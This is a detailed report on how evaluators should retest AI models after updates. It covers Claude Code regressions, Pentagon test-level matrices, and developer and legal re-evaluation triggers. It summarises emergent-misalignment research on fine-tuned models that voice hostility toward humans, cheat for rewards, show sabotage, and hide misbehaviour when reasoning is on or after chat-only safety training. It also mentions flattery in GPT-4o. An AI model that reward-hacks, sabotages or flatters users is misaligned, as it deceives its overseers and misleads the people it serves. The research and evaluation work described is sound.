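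Several weeks of internal testing found no regression from the length limit. Engineers discovered the harm only later, when they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Anthropic said that each change reached a different part of its traffic on a different schedule, but it didn't say what share of users were affected. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the tool had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing first. This shift fits Anthropic's explanation, but her analysis can't establish how common it was among all users.

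Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version of Claude Code, rather than the version they had been using to try out new features. As with the F-35, people had tested a different configuration from the one users received. Anthropic also said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and release riskier changes gradually. One user quoted by InfoQ had simply asked to be told when the prompt changes. Anthropic promised to explain its product decisions in more depth, but it did not promise to tell users about prompt changes.

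### Why changes to a trained model are harder to trace

In ordinary software, engineers can trace what a change might affect. If they edit a function that calculates tax, they can search the code for the other functions that call it, and testers can concentrate on those. This can take time, as the idle-session bug shows. But once Anthropic's engineers had found the faulty change, they could say what it was, fix it and check the fix. With the prompt, they could delete one line and measure the result.

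A neural network has no equivalent of that line. The same weights contribute to many unrelated behaviours, and further training typically shifts all of them a little. Chauvin and colleagues used this to build a detector, which sends a model the single letter "x" and records the probabilities of the answer's first token. Those probabilities changed measurably after as little as one step of fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples), even though the training example was an ordinary conversation unrelated to the letter. The shift shows that the model changed, but not which useful behaviours changed, if any.

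A map of which parts of the network do what may not last either. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) reports that during training the model's behaviour settled while the neurons responsible for it kept changing. Researchers have also not found a reliable internal signal of where a new version will fail. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared successive open models on programming tasks. One candidate signal, the change in an answer's probability, scored 0.80 at identifying tasks that Qwen2 passed but Qwen2.5 failed, and only 0.59 for the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. A score of 0.5 appears to represent chance.

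Training a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, for instance that AI should enslave humanity. Training on the same code had little effect when they presented it as serving an educational purpose. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) summarises this work and what followed.

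The size of the effect varies widely. In 2025, Dickson repeated the insecure-code training on nine open models and got misaligned answers only 0.68 per cent of the time, against 0.07 per cent without it. The rate doubled when the questions asked for answers in a structured data format. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the damage as broad but uneven across questions, so a small sample of unrelated questions could easily miss it.

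An experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, also from 2025, came closer to an ordinary update. Their model learned to cheat to earn rewards while training on real coding tasks, then showed misalignment on six evaluations, including one for sabotage. Further safety training on chat-style questions made its chat evaluations look good again, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools.

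Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on answers to medical questions. In some runs every answer was sound, and in others a set proportion, up to 100 per cent, gave advice that was harmful in ways that are hard to spot. Kaplan then tested the models on other things, such as whether they would accept being stopped, seek resources they did not need or comply with harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B's answers got worse as the harmful share rose. Qwen3.5-9B reasons before it answers, and up to a harmful share of 75 per cent its answers looked the same as after training on correct advice alone. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the share rose.

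So an update that only reduces reasoning, perhaps to save money, could expose a change made to the weights long before. Kaplan recommends testing safety with reasoning both on and off. Overall scores can also hide such changes. In a preliminary run, the combined score for seven kinds of behaviour stayed the same, although the scores for two of them clearly changed.

Most of these experiments used deliberately harmful data, which developers don't knowingly train on. But Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning on harmless data can also erode a model's safety training. None of this work measures how often commercial updates have such side effects.

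### How commercial models have changed between versions

Researchers were already tracking commercial chatbots in 2023. *ChatLog* (2023) put questions from 21 benchmarks to ChatGPT, some daily and some monthly. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which attracted much more attention, gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent, while GPT-3.5's improved.

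After headlines about whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model can have a capability without displaying it in response to a particular prompt. The first version of the study by Chen and colleagues used only primes. The March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite", so the test recorded a change in guessing as a loss of ability. According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023), the decline disappeared when the models were tested on 500 composite numbers. The figures of 84 and 51 per cent come from a revised version that included composites. Chen and colleagues attribute this fall partly to the June model being less likely to reason step by step when asked.

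The coding test had a related weakness. The prompt asked for code alone, and in June GPT-4 added formatting marks around it, which counted as failure. With the marks removed, its score rose from 50 per cent in March to 70 per cent in June. The critics were right that GPT-4 had not become worse at programming, but the added marks were a regression for a customer whose software ran the answers directly.

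Output formats still change between versions. In a small manual test of Claude versions, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python. An overall correctness score can hide such faults. With Sonnet 4, one database function passed every test one day and failed one test the next. The paper's tentative explanation is an unannounced change to the infrastructure, but a single failure could equally be ordinary variation.

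Later studies have tested whether a model called by the same API name keeps behaving the same way. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one name, two months apart, and found that the balance between helpful and harmful behaviour had reversed. That name was an alias, so some change was to be expected. Facchini tested a fixed name, and the result is more surprising.

Facchini had models decide whether and how much to invest in a start-up, varying only the founder's name and university. He sent the same 5,400 requests to gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 in September 2025 and again in September 2026. The pattern across nine effects differed between the two years (p = 0.005). The advantage for founders from elite universities shrank by about a fifth, and an advantage for French names disappeared. Results from a repeat five weeks after the second run did not detectably differ from that run's results.

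The result has two weaknesses. No single effect passed the strictest test, so the evidence is the overall pattern. The 2025 run also did not log which model had answered, so Facchini can't tell a change of serving software from a change of weights. Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes on the 19 OpenAI endpoints (API addresses, each serving one model) that they monitored in 2025. That doesn't contradict Facchini, because their monitoring ended long before the second run and they had set the alarm to ignore small shifts.

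Facchini also compared old models with their successors. Among founders who got money from DeepSeek's models, the gap between the amounts awarded to elite and other founders fell from about €30,000 with the old model to €9,000 with the new one. But the gap in their chances of getting any money rose from 7 to 33 percentage points, so a tester who repeated only the first measure would have reported an improvement.

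*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) reports the largest shifts. It used successive models to review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 62 per cent of 183 randomly drawn papers worth accepting, and Opus 5.5 rated 10 per cent. On 60 papers, the share fell from 68 per cent with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15 per cent with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper got a more favourable verdict from the newer model in either comparison. Running the same version again on a sample of 24 papers changed at most five verdicts. Human reviewers gave favourable ratings in 31 per cent of their reviews of that sample, which is between the shares for the two Opus versions, so the shift, though large, doesn't establish which version judges better.

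Guo then tried to find where the change came from. Replacing Claude Code's system prompt with a single line cut Opus 4.6's accept share from 82 to 57 per cent on the smaller sample but changed none of Opus 5.5's ratings. The effect of a prompt change therefore depends on the model, and a developer who tests the two separately may miss their combined effect. The gap between versions stayed large whichever prompt Guo used.

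Next, Guo removed the scores from the written reviews and had each version rate both versions' critiques. The later version's critiques alone lowered the accept share by 35 points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. Much of the change was therefore in what the models wrote about the papers, not just in how they turned their critiques into scores. An outsider can trace the change to a stage of the task in this way, but can't find out what in the training caused it.

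### A configuration record

An evaluator needs to record the configuration with every result. The Pentagon's September 2026 instruction calls for model versions, but the Anthropic cases show how much a version name leaves out. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, treats the model version, request settings and serving date as parts of the system under test. The table adds fields that Facchini, Guo and Kaplan recommend, and others that would have helped in the two Anthropic cases.

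| Field | What to log | If the developer does not disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name requested, name returned, and any fingerprint the API supplies | Request a fixed version and save the raw answers |
| Route | App or API, hosting company, and build number of the app | Test through the route that users take |
| Date | Start and end of every run, with time zone | Check later against changelogs and status notices |
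| Developer's instructions | Full text, or the date of the last published version | Enter "unknown" and repeat probe questions in the app |
| Reasoning and other settings | Each value, and whether the tester chose it or left the default | Set values explicitly; test with reasoning on and off |
| Tools and memory | Tools available, permissions, and what history the model receives | Include long sessions and sessions resumed after a break |
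| Filters | Known filters and their dates; refusals, counted separately | Repeat harmless questions on sensitive subjects |
| Serving software | Any announced change or incident | Send probe questions daily |
| The test itself | Exact prompts, scoring rules, and the version of any AI model that grades answers | The evaluator controls this field |

The last row matters because the evaluator's own tools can change. Facchini could rule out a change in wording only because the study had saved the full prompts in 2025. The developer of an AI grader may also update it, and Guo's results show how much a new version can change the grades.

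Where the developer offers a fixed version, the evaluator should use it and watch for its withdrawal. Facchini advises testing again after a withdrawal notice, a redirect or a changed fingerprint. But the serving software can change while the version's name stays the same. The best available way to detect such changes is to send a small set of probe questions every day in exactly the same form. Answers vary even when nothing has changed, so the evaluator has to send each question several times and learn the normal spread before treating a shift as a sign of change.

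Chauvin and colleagues estimate that probing a model every hour with their one-letter prompt would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Over more than four months, they monitored 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly published weights, whose users might expect more stability. They asked several of the companies that ran these endpoints about earlier cases. Two did not reply and two would not share details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

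The method needs an API that reports token probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints reported them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this requirement by comparing only the text of answers to specially chosen inputs, and tests the approach on 131 endpoints. *You've Changed* (2025) suggests that developers share the work through community-run observatories.

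Neither kind of probe shows whether a change made the model worse, and Chauvin's can't distinguish a new model from new serving software. An evaluator therefore also needs probes taken from real use, such as a form the model must fill in correctly or a file it must not delete without asking. Some of these have to run in the app, because probes sent through the API would have missed all three of the Claude Code changes.

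It also helps to test the old version once more before it becomes unavailable. Facchini could run an old model and its successor on the same day only for OpenAI. The old Google, DeepSeek and Mistral versions were no longer available, so Facchini had to compare runs a year apart and could not separate the effect of the new model from the effects of other changes during that year.

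## Deciding how much of the evaluation to repeat

Once evaluators know what an update has changed, they must decide how much of the old evaluation to repeat. Repeating all of it gives the best evidence but can take longer than the gap between updates. Repeating only the tests of the changed part is quick but misses regressions elsewhere. The Pentagon test office dealt with this by setting a *level of test* for each release of military software, which is the amount of independent operational testing appropriate to the release's risk.

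The office's 2003 guidelines had four levels. Michael Gilmore, then the office's director, reduced them to three in *Guidelines for Operational Test and Evaluation of Information and Business Systems* (2010) and provided a simpler matrix for choosing between them.

### The 2010 method

The operational test agency begins by listing the capabilities in a release, meaning the useful things the release lets people do. Searching supply records would count, for example, but a faster database driver would not. A release can be anything that reaches users, from a small patch to a change in a business process.

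Next, the agency identifies what could go wrong with each capability, with help from the programme office, users' representatives and threat specialists. Gilmore gives more than 50 example questions in four categories, covering the software itself, its connections to other systems, training and everyday use, and security. According to the guidelines, many people blame human and organisational factors when information technology projects fall short.

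The agency then rates each risk from 1 to 3 for likelihood and impact. A likelihood of 1 means testers can reasonably assume the problem won't occur, 2 means it is possible but not likely, and 3 means it would not be surprising. An impact of 1 is a nuisance that doesn't harm the mission. An impact of 2 is a problem that degrades the mission, or one that would stop it but has a workaround. An impact of 3 is a problem that stops the mission and has no workaround, and it may also seriously damage other systems or injure people.

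Because impact refers to the mission, a function can fail completely and still rate 1 if another system does the same job. Extra cost and delay don't count. Agencies may use their own scales, but Gilmore's three-point example fits a matrix that gives the level of test for each risk:

| | Impact 1 (minimal) | Impact 2 (moderate) | Impact 3 (severe or catastrophic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood 3 (likely)** | II | III | III |
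| **Likelihood 2 (possible)** | I | II | III |
| **Likelihood 1 (negligible)** | I | I | II |

Each capability's level is the highest among its risks, so one release can contain a capability that needs a full operational test and several that don't.

Level I is meant for maintenance upgrades and for patches with minor enhancements. The agency relies mainly on tests that others run, such as developmental tests, though it can ask for extra test cases. It observes the software in realistic use before writing its own assessment. The agency itself approves the assessment plan, even for a programme on the test office's oversight list.

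Level II adds an independent event, in which typical users work with the software in a realistic setting while the agency checks the specific risks it has identified. The agency approves the plan for this event too. Level II suits modest, self-contained capabilities. At both level I and level II, the agency must confirm that the programme has a plan for recovering from failures.

Level III is a full, independent operational test of whether the capability is effective, suitable and secure. It suits significant or new capabilities that could badly disrupt a mission. The test office must approve the plan and receives all the data for its own analysis.

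For programmes on the oversight list, the agency must also send its ratings and proposed level to the test office for approval, so it can't assign a release to level I on its own.

### Rules against rating too low

Managers of a programme that is behind schedule have a reason to want low ratings. If the agency lowers its likelihood rating for a severe problem from 2 to 1, the release drops from level III to level II, and the test plan no longer needs the test office's approval. Gilmore's main protection against this is an instruction that testers rate the likelihood high when in doubt.

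Another rule requires testers to examine irreversible changes, such as a one-way conversion of data, at level II or III, whatever level the matrix gives. For example, an AI developer might convert users' saved conversations into a format that the previous version can't read. An evaluator could reasonably rate that conversion 1 for both likelihood and impact, which gives level I. The rule would raise it to level II, because a rollback would not restore the conversations.

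Gilmore also asks how much the hardware and software have changed in total since the last full operational test. The same question appears in the 2003 guidelines. It is the only question about how changes add up across releases, and it is weaker than the other rules because neither document sets an amount of change that would require a new test. An agency can therefore record a large total change and proceed without one.

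### An AI update rated with the matrix

Suppose a housing association uses an AI assistant to draft replies to tenants' letters. The developer prepares an update that makes its tone warmer and lets it send emails by itself.

The evaluator's main worry about the tone is that some replies will sound too familiar and staff will have to edit them. This is possible (likelihood 2) but only a nuisance (impact 1), so the matrix gives level I. The developer's tests can supply most of the evidence, as long as the evaluator adds some cases and watches staff use the drafts.

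Sending emails has several risks. The assistant might send the same reply twice, which the evaluator rates 2 for likelihood and 1 for impact, or level I. Staff might stop checking the assistant's replies now that it can send them itself, which rates 2 and 2, or level II. The assistant might also send one tenant's medical details to another, which is possible (2) and severe (3), or level III. The highest level applies to the whole capability, so the association should not switch it on until its staff have used it in a full independent test.

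The developer could lower the level of test by changing the product. If the assistant held each email until a member of staff approved it, users would have a workaround for a wrong address. Under Gilmore's definitions, the impact would then fall to 2 and the level of test to II. The lower rating depends on staff reading the emails before approving them, so the level II test would have to check whether they do.

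### How six small updates add up

Now suppose the developer gives up on sending emails and releases six smaller updates over several months. The evaluator rates them one at a time:

| Update | Layer it changes | Likelihood | Impact | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter developer's instructions | Instructions | 2 | 1 | I |
| Less reasoning by default | Settings | 1 | 2 | I |
| Longer record of past letters | Memory | 2 | 1 | I |
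| Retraining for a warmer tone | Weights | 2 | 1 | I |
| Looser filter for abusive letters | Filters | 1 | 2 | I |
| Faster serving software | Serving software | 1 | 2 | I |

Although each rating is easy to defend, by the sixth update the developer has changed every one of these layers since the last full test. The evaluator has assessed each update, mostly from the developer's data, but no housing officer has tried the combined product in an independent test.

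Some failures may appear only when changes are combined. One of Kaplan's small models showed the damage from its training only when its reasoning was switched off. Retraining the housing assistant and reducing its reasoning could likewise each look harmless alone but cause problems together.

Even without such combinations, small risks accumulate. Suppose each update has a 10 per cent chance of causing a problem that the level I assessment misses. If those chances are independent, there is a 47 per cent chance that at least one of the six updates has caused such a problem. Gilmore doesn't attach percentages to the ratings, but a problem with a nearly even chance would not be surprising, so it fits likelihood 3. At that likelihood, even a minimal impact calls for level II and a moderate one calls for level III.

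In the 2003 guidelines, DOT&E partly addressed this by allowing testers to rate the total impact one step above the highest single rating when one increment had many small potential impacts. The 2010 guidelines use only the highest rating, so no number of level I risks adds up to level II. Even the 2003 provision applied only within a single increment, so it would not have covered impacts spread across six separate updates.

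Under a better rule, evaluators would compare each new version with the configuration that last went through a level III test, and rate the whole difference as if it were one update. That rating is still a judgement, so the rule also needs a fixed limit. For example, a level III test could be due at the fifth change since the last one, or after six months, whichever comes first. Evaluators should count changes rather than releases, or a developer could stay under the limit by bundling several changes into one release. Only another level III test would reset the count.

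Under this rule, the developer could not release the housing assistant's looser filter until the whole product had passed a full test. The limits of five changes and six months are arbitrary, and a developer who adjusts serving software every week would need a different count. But an optimistic evaluator can't use favorable ratings to get around any fixed limit.

### Which AI products resemble business software

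The 2010 guidelines covered information and business systems. They excluded weapons, as well as command and control systems, which the 2003 version had covered. In a footnote, Gilmore concedes that a risk-based approach could apply to any programme but calls it "unlikely to be helpful" for other systems, because risks to life are so common. Nearly every release of weapons software would presumably need level III, so the ratings would save little testing.

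AI products fall on both sides of that line. An assistant that drafts letters to tenants is much like the software Gilmore had in mind. One that recommends drug doses or operates machinery is closer to what the guidelines excluded, and its evaluator should start from a full test. A general-purpose chatbot is harder to place because a wrong answer that is a nuisance to one user can be dangerous to another. Its evaluator should rate the impact for the most serious reasonably foreseeable use, since an average across users would hide the dangerous cases.

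DOT&E's *OT of Software-Intensive Systems* uses a lower-risk system as its example. It gives extracts from the test plan for the Global Combat Support System – Joint, a web-based system that people use only to query databases. The developers use agile methods, and the test agency sets a level of test for each planned release. Every operational test covers the whole system, with regression tests of existing functions "as appropriate". This gives testers a chance to find faults that come from combined changes, but the plan doesn't specify how much regression testing to do.

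The extracts contain no test results, and Gilmore's guidelines include no data on whether releases with low ratings turned out to be safe. The two documents explain how to apply the method, but they give no evidence of how well the ratings predict failures.

### The trouble with predicting side effects

A more serious problem for AI is that evaluators have to predict which functions an update will affect. For business software, they can ask the developers which parts of the program a change touches. But training a model can have side effects that nobody can predict, so an update may break a function the evaluators didn't plan to retest.

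Two earlier updates show how an evaluator could underrate an update's impact. Anthropic's limit on the length of Claude Code's messages made its coding worse, but an evaluator would probably have listed the capability as "shorter messages" and rated its impact 1. The housing assistant's warmer tone could turn into flattery, as GPT-4o's did. The impact would no longer be minimal if the assistant started to agree with tenants who were wrong about their rent.

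This uncertainty also affects the likelihood rating, because likelihood 1 requires a reasonable assumption that a problem won't occur. After retraining, an evaluator has little basis for that assumption about any function, so the lowest rating available is effectively 2. At that likelihood, every function that could fail severely needs level III, so a product with even one such function would need a full test after every retraining.

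That may be the right answer for a dangerous product, but it is expensive for a developer who retrains every month. The developer would be under pressure to rate the likelihood as 1 anyway. The 2003 guidelines suit evaluators of AI better than the 2010 matrix, because they advised testers to give impact more weight than likelihood, while the matrix treats the two equally. Evaluators of AI can often work out how serious a failure would be even when they can't estimate its probability.

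### A fixed set of tests for every update

One remedy is to run a small, fixed set of tests on every update, whatever its rating. The set would cover the product's most important functions, including those the developer did not mean to change, so the evaluator wouldn't have to guess which functions are at risk.

The standard sequence in the Department of Defense's software manual includes regression tests before new code enters the test environment, before it moves to a near-copy of the live system, and before it enters the live system. The manual defines regression testing as a search for defects in "unchanged areas" of the software. A retrained model may have no unchanged areas, which is a reason to test more widely.

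The remedy is also much easier to apply to AI than to the F-35, since a program can send a few hundred prompts to a model overnight. It takes more time and effort when people have to grade the answers or when the tests involve long sessions in the app.

The strongest evidence against relying on a fixed set of tests comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic's automated tests missed two of the three harmful changes. A set of short, fresh sessions would never have caught the idle-session bug, and engineers needed a broader set of evaluations to measure the harm from the length limit.

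The number of tasks repeated also matters. If an update causes failures in 1 per cent of tasks, a set of 50 tasks drawn at random from real use has only about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one failure. With 200 tasks, the chance is about 87 per cent. A small set can find common failures and failures in functions that somebody thought to include, but it can't establish that everything else still works.

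The fixed set should therefore be a minimum, run in addition to the tests required by the matrix. A clean result should not lower the level of test given by the matrix. If a new failure appears in a function that the evaluator had not listed, the level should rise, because the prediction was wrong. Until someone finds the cause, the evaluator could rate the likelihood as 3 for every function outside the original list. Functions with minimal impact would then need level II, and all others level III.

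### Deciding in advance what triggers a new test

The December 2024 rules kept the idea of a level of test but changed how testers choose it. The software manual calls for a "risk-based" level but does not define any levels. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.100* (2024), a manual on test planning, gives nine example factors, including how complex the system is, how adequate earlier tests were, how closely the test environment resembles real operations, and how sensitive the system is to failure or compromise. Testers use these factors to decide how much independent testing they need and how much earlier data they can reuse. They should update the assessment periodically.

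This approach is more flexible than the matrix, and it prompts testers to ask whether the existing evidence is any good. But two teams could look at the same nine factors and reach different conclusions, with no table to show where they disagreed. Official advice also still points to the matrix, since *Defense Business Systems (DBS)*, an undated guidance page from the Defense Acquisition University, refers programmes to the 2010 guidelines for setting the level of test.

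The 2010 method had no plan, written in advance, for testing a system again after it enters service, but the new rules for AI require one. Under the Department of Defense's AI manual, the programme manager must set the criteria that will trigger new operational testing and reporting after fielding. The overall test strategy must identify which measurements testers will need to repeat as the system gets new sensors or data, or as threats change. It must also include a plan for monitoring changes in the design or the surroundings that might require more testing.

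The detailed test plans must state when, how and how often developers train the models, which regression tests follow, and how any changes in performance relate to earlier testing. The manual covers deliberate updates and also *model drift*, a change in performance that can occur without an update, for instance because incoming data no longer resembles the training data. The time limit is worth keeping because a rule that counts only the developer's changes would miss drift.

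The manual leaves the criteria to each programme and gives no numbers, although the parent instruction from the Department of Defense calls for "clear and quantifiable" triggers. It matters that the test organisations help set these triggers, because the programme manager is also responsible for the schedule. The test office must also approve the test strategy for programmes on the oversight list, but that list is now much shorter than when the rules came out.

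The AI manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers. It explicitly excludes generative AI until test procedures mature, so its triggers don't apply to chatbots or coding assistants. Developers of those systems can still set triggers of their own, because they can write down the conditions for a new test before there is a settled way to run it.

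For the housing assistant, the triggers could be any retraining, any new tool, the first use by another department, or a doubling of the share of drafts that staff have to correct. Anyone can check the first three against the configuration record and the list of users. They can check the last only if the evaluator measured the correction rate during the original test.

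## When company policies and laws require an updated model to be evaluated again

Under the Pentagon's matrix, testers rate every release, however small. AI developers' safety policies begin more narrowly, with whether the model could now add to the risk of a catastrophe, such as a biological attack. If an update doesn't change the answer, the developer can usually rely on earlier tests. A *trigger* is the condition that requires the developer to assess the model again.

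These policies cover only the most severe risks, so a developer can comply fully and still release an update that breaks ordinary functions.

### Anthropic's timetable

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets both a timetable and a trigger. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model that was public on a chosen date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic releases a version the day after that date, about seven months could pass before a report covers it. Anthropic also publishes a system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards, when it releases a new model, but the policy doesn't specify which tests the card must cover.

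Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy doesn't define "significantly" or list the evaluations that staff must repeat.

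An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect from October 2024, required a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains in efficiency, so doubling both gives a fourfold increase. Enough small updates would eventually have triggered an assessment.

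The current trigger can miss a gradual rise in capability. Each time Anthropic publishes an analysis of a slightly better model, that model becomes the new baseline, so a long series of small improvements might never include a "significant" one. The timetable is the main protection against this.

Anthropic may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. The misalignment chapter of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) is more than 60 pages long and concentrates on Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called "Model 2", with about a page on the company's other models. One of the chapter's four arguments against severe hidden misalignment is based on experience with earlier Anthropic models, but another is based on an alignment assessment of the models themselves.

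Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, shows how the older trigger worked for a minor version. In an addendum to the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic explained that the new version had reached neither numerical limit, so the policory required no new tests for catastrophic risk. The company ran automated tests anyway and kept Opus 4's safeguards. The addendum reported new results from the automated tests, but the evidence from more expensive tests still came from Opus 4.

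### Google DeepMind's check after training

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. Before the first external release of a new model, the company makes a *critical capability assessment*. This measures how close the model is to capability levels at which it could cause severe harm without safeguards, for instance by helping someone launch a cyberattack. The company may skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers.

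A later version needs another full assessment only if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes that the increase could "materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks.

To decide whether an updated model must be evaluated again, Google runs a smaller check on various versions after a post-training run. Staff look at the model's origin, size, types of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks. They may also run light versions of the dangerous-capability tests.

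Google compares each new version with the last one that had a full assessment, even if other versions came in between. Small gains across updates therefore add up until they are large enough to matter, which Gilmore's 2010 matrix could not ensure. Google also sets "alert thresholds" a little below its critical levels to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. This margin is the main reason it can be reasonable to apply an earlier result to a minor version.

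But both conditions concern gains in capability. Suppose further training leaves a model's knowledge of biology unchanged but makes it refuse fewer dangerous requests. The new version would be more dangerous but meet neither condition. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data can have this effect. Google monitors models after release and tests its safeguards in other ways, so it might still notice, but the conditions would not require a full assessment.

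### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a voluntary policy on severe risks, separate from the company's document on its legal duties. It applies to a new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards report doesn't address. A change in how people can use an unchanged model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, also counts if it makes the earlier reports inapplicable.

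The policy also covers minor updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. To identify them, OpenAI has to test minor updates routinely, before it knows whether the policy applies.

The wording may soon change, since Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework. OpenAI was still applying it on 1 September, when it placed a forthcoming model, Astra, at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company had earlier thought Astra might reach that level and became convinced after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations. A risk assessment can therefore go out of date when testers learn more, even if the model hasn't changed.

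OpenAI announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026). Under the framework, the company updates its report on a model covered by EU law if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". The framework's examples are a material change in capability through post-training, a riskier use or integration of the model, and a serious incident.

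For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether an update is due. It can skip the update in any of these cases:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's code of practice.

OpenAI may also run lighter evaluations "from time to time", for example when it releases an updated model. This wording doesn't commit OpenAI to running them, whereas Google describes its check after post-training as its regular practice.

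### The EU code and California's SB 53

OpenAI takes its six-month rule from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most powerful general-purpose models.

The code requires signatories to update a model's report whenever they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting its risks no longer holds, not only when its capabilities increase. That can happen because the model's tendencies have changed, it has new tools, or it now uses more computing power to answer. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the full risk assessment before the change reaches the market.

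The code therefore covers the model that refuses fewer dangerous requests, as long as the developer notices the difference. The code's first exemption from the six-month update applies only if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools are all unchanged, but OpenAI's summary of the code mentions only capabilities.

A developer can carry evidence over from a *reference model*, an earlier model whose risks it has good reason to consider acceptable. Under Appendix 2.2, a new model is "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three main conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause severe harm. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be at most negligibly higher than the reference model's. And the developer must know of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards likely to raise the risk. A model that qualifies can also skip the independent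 external evaluation that the code otherwise expects.

This exemption suits a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. It is harder to use for an ordinary upgrade, because developers usually release upgrades to raise benchmark scores.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a simpler trigger. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The report gives the release date, intended uses, supported languages and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of third parties.

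The law requires the developer to publish a report but doesn't require new tests. The report summarises assessments made under the developer's own safety framework, so if that framework lets the developer reuse old results for an update, the report may contain little new information.

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified" either. It requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. Google's two conditions do this. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the law, but the framework doesn't define a substantial modification. Its detailed rules on updating reports apply to models covered by the EU Act.

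The wording suits the companies. Anthropic had proposed that transparency rules require developers to update system cards when they substantially modify a model. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53 and the EU Act. California lawmakers also left the companies to define a central term.

### Changes approved in advance: the FDA's approach

A maker of medical software must normally apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the maker can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, changes that follow it need no new submission.

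The plan has three parts. The maker describes each change it expects to make. It sets out a protocol for each one, including the data it will use, how it will retrain and test the software, and what result is good enough. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together. Assessing them together addresses the problem of six small updates that each look harmless, as long as all six are in the plan.

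Caption Guidance, software that gives a nurse or doctor instructions for moving an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart, has a change control plan. The FDA authorised the software in February 2020 and singled out the maker's use of the plan in a 2021 action plan on medical AI.

Suppose the plan let the maker retrain the software on images from more hospitals. The details here are invented, but the steps follow the FDA's design:

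1. The maker checks that the plan lists this kind of retraining.
2. It retrains the software and sets aside images from other patients for the test.
3. Heart specialists judge the pictures that users obtain with the new version. The plan requires them to find at least 90 per cent good enough for diagnosis, with no view of the heart worse than under the authorised version.
4. If the result is 93 per cent and no view is worse, the maker updates the instructions for users, records the change and releases it. If the result is 88 per cent, the maker cannot release the new version under the plan.

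The maker would have to apply again if it wanted the software to diagnose heart failure as well, because the plan would not cover that use.

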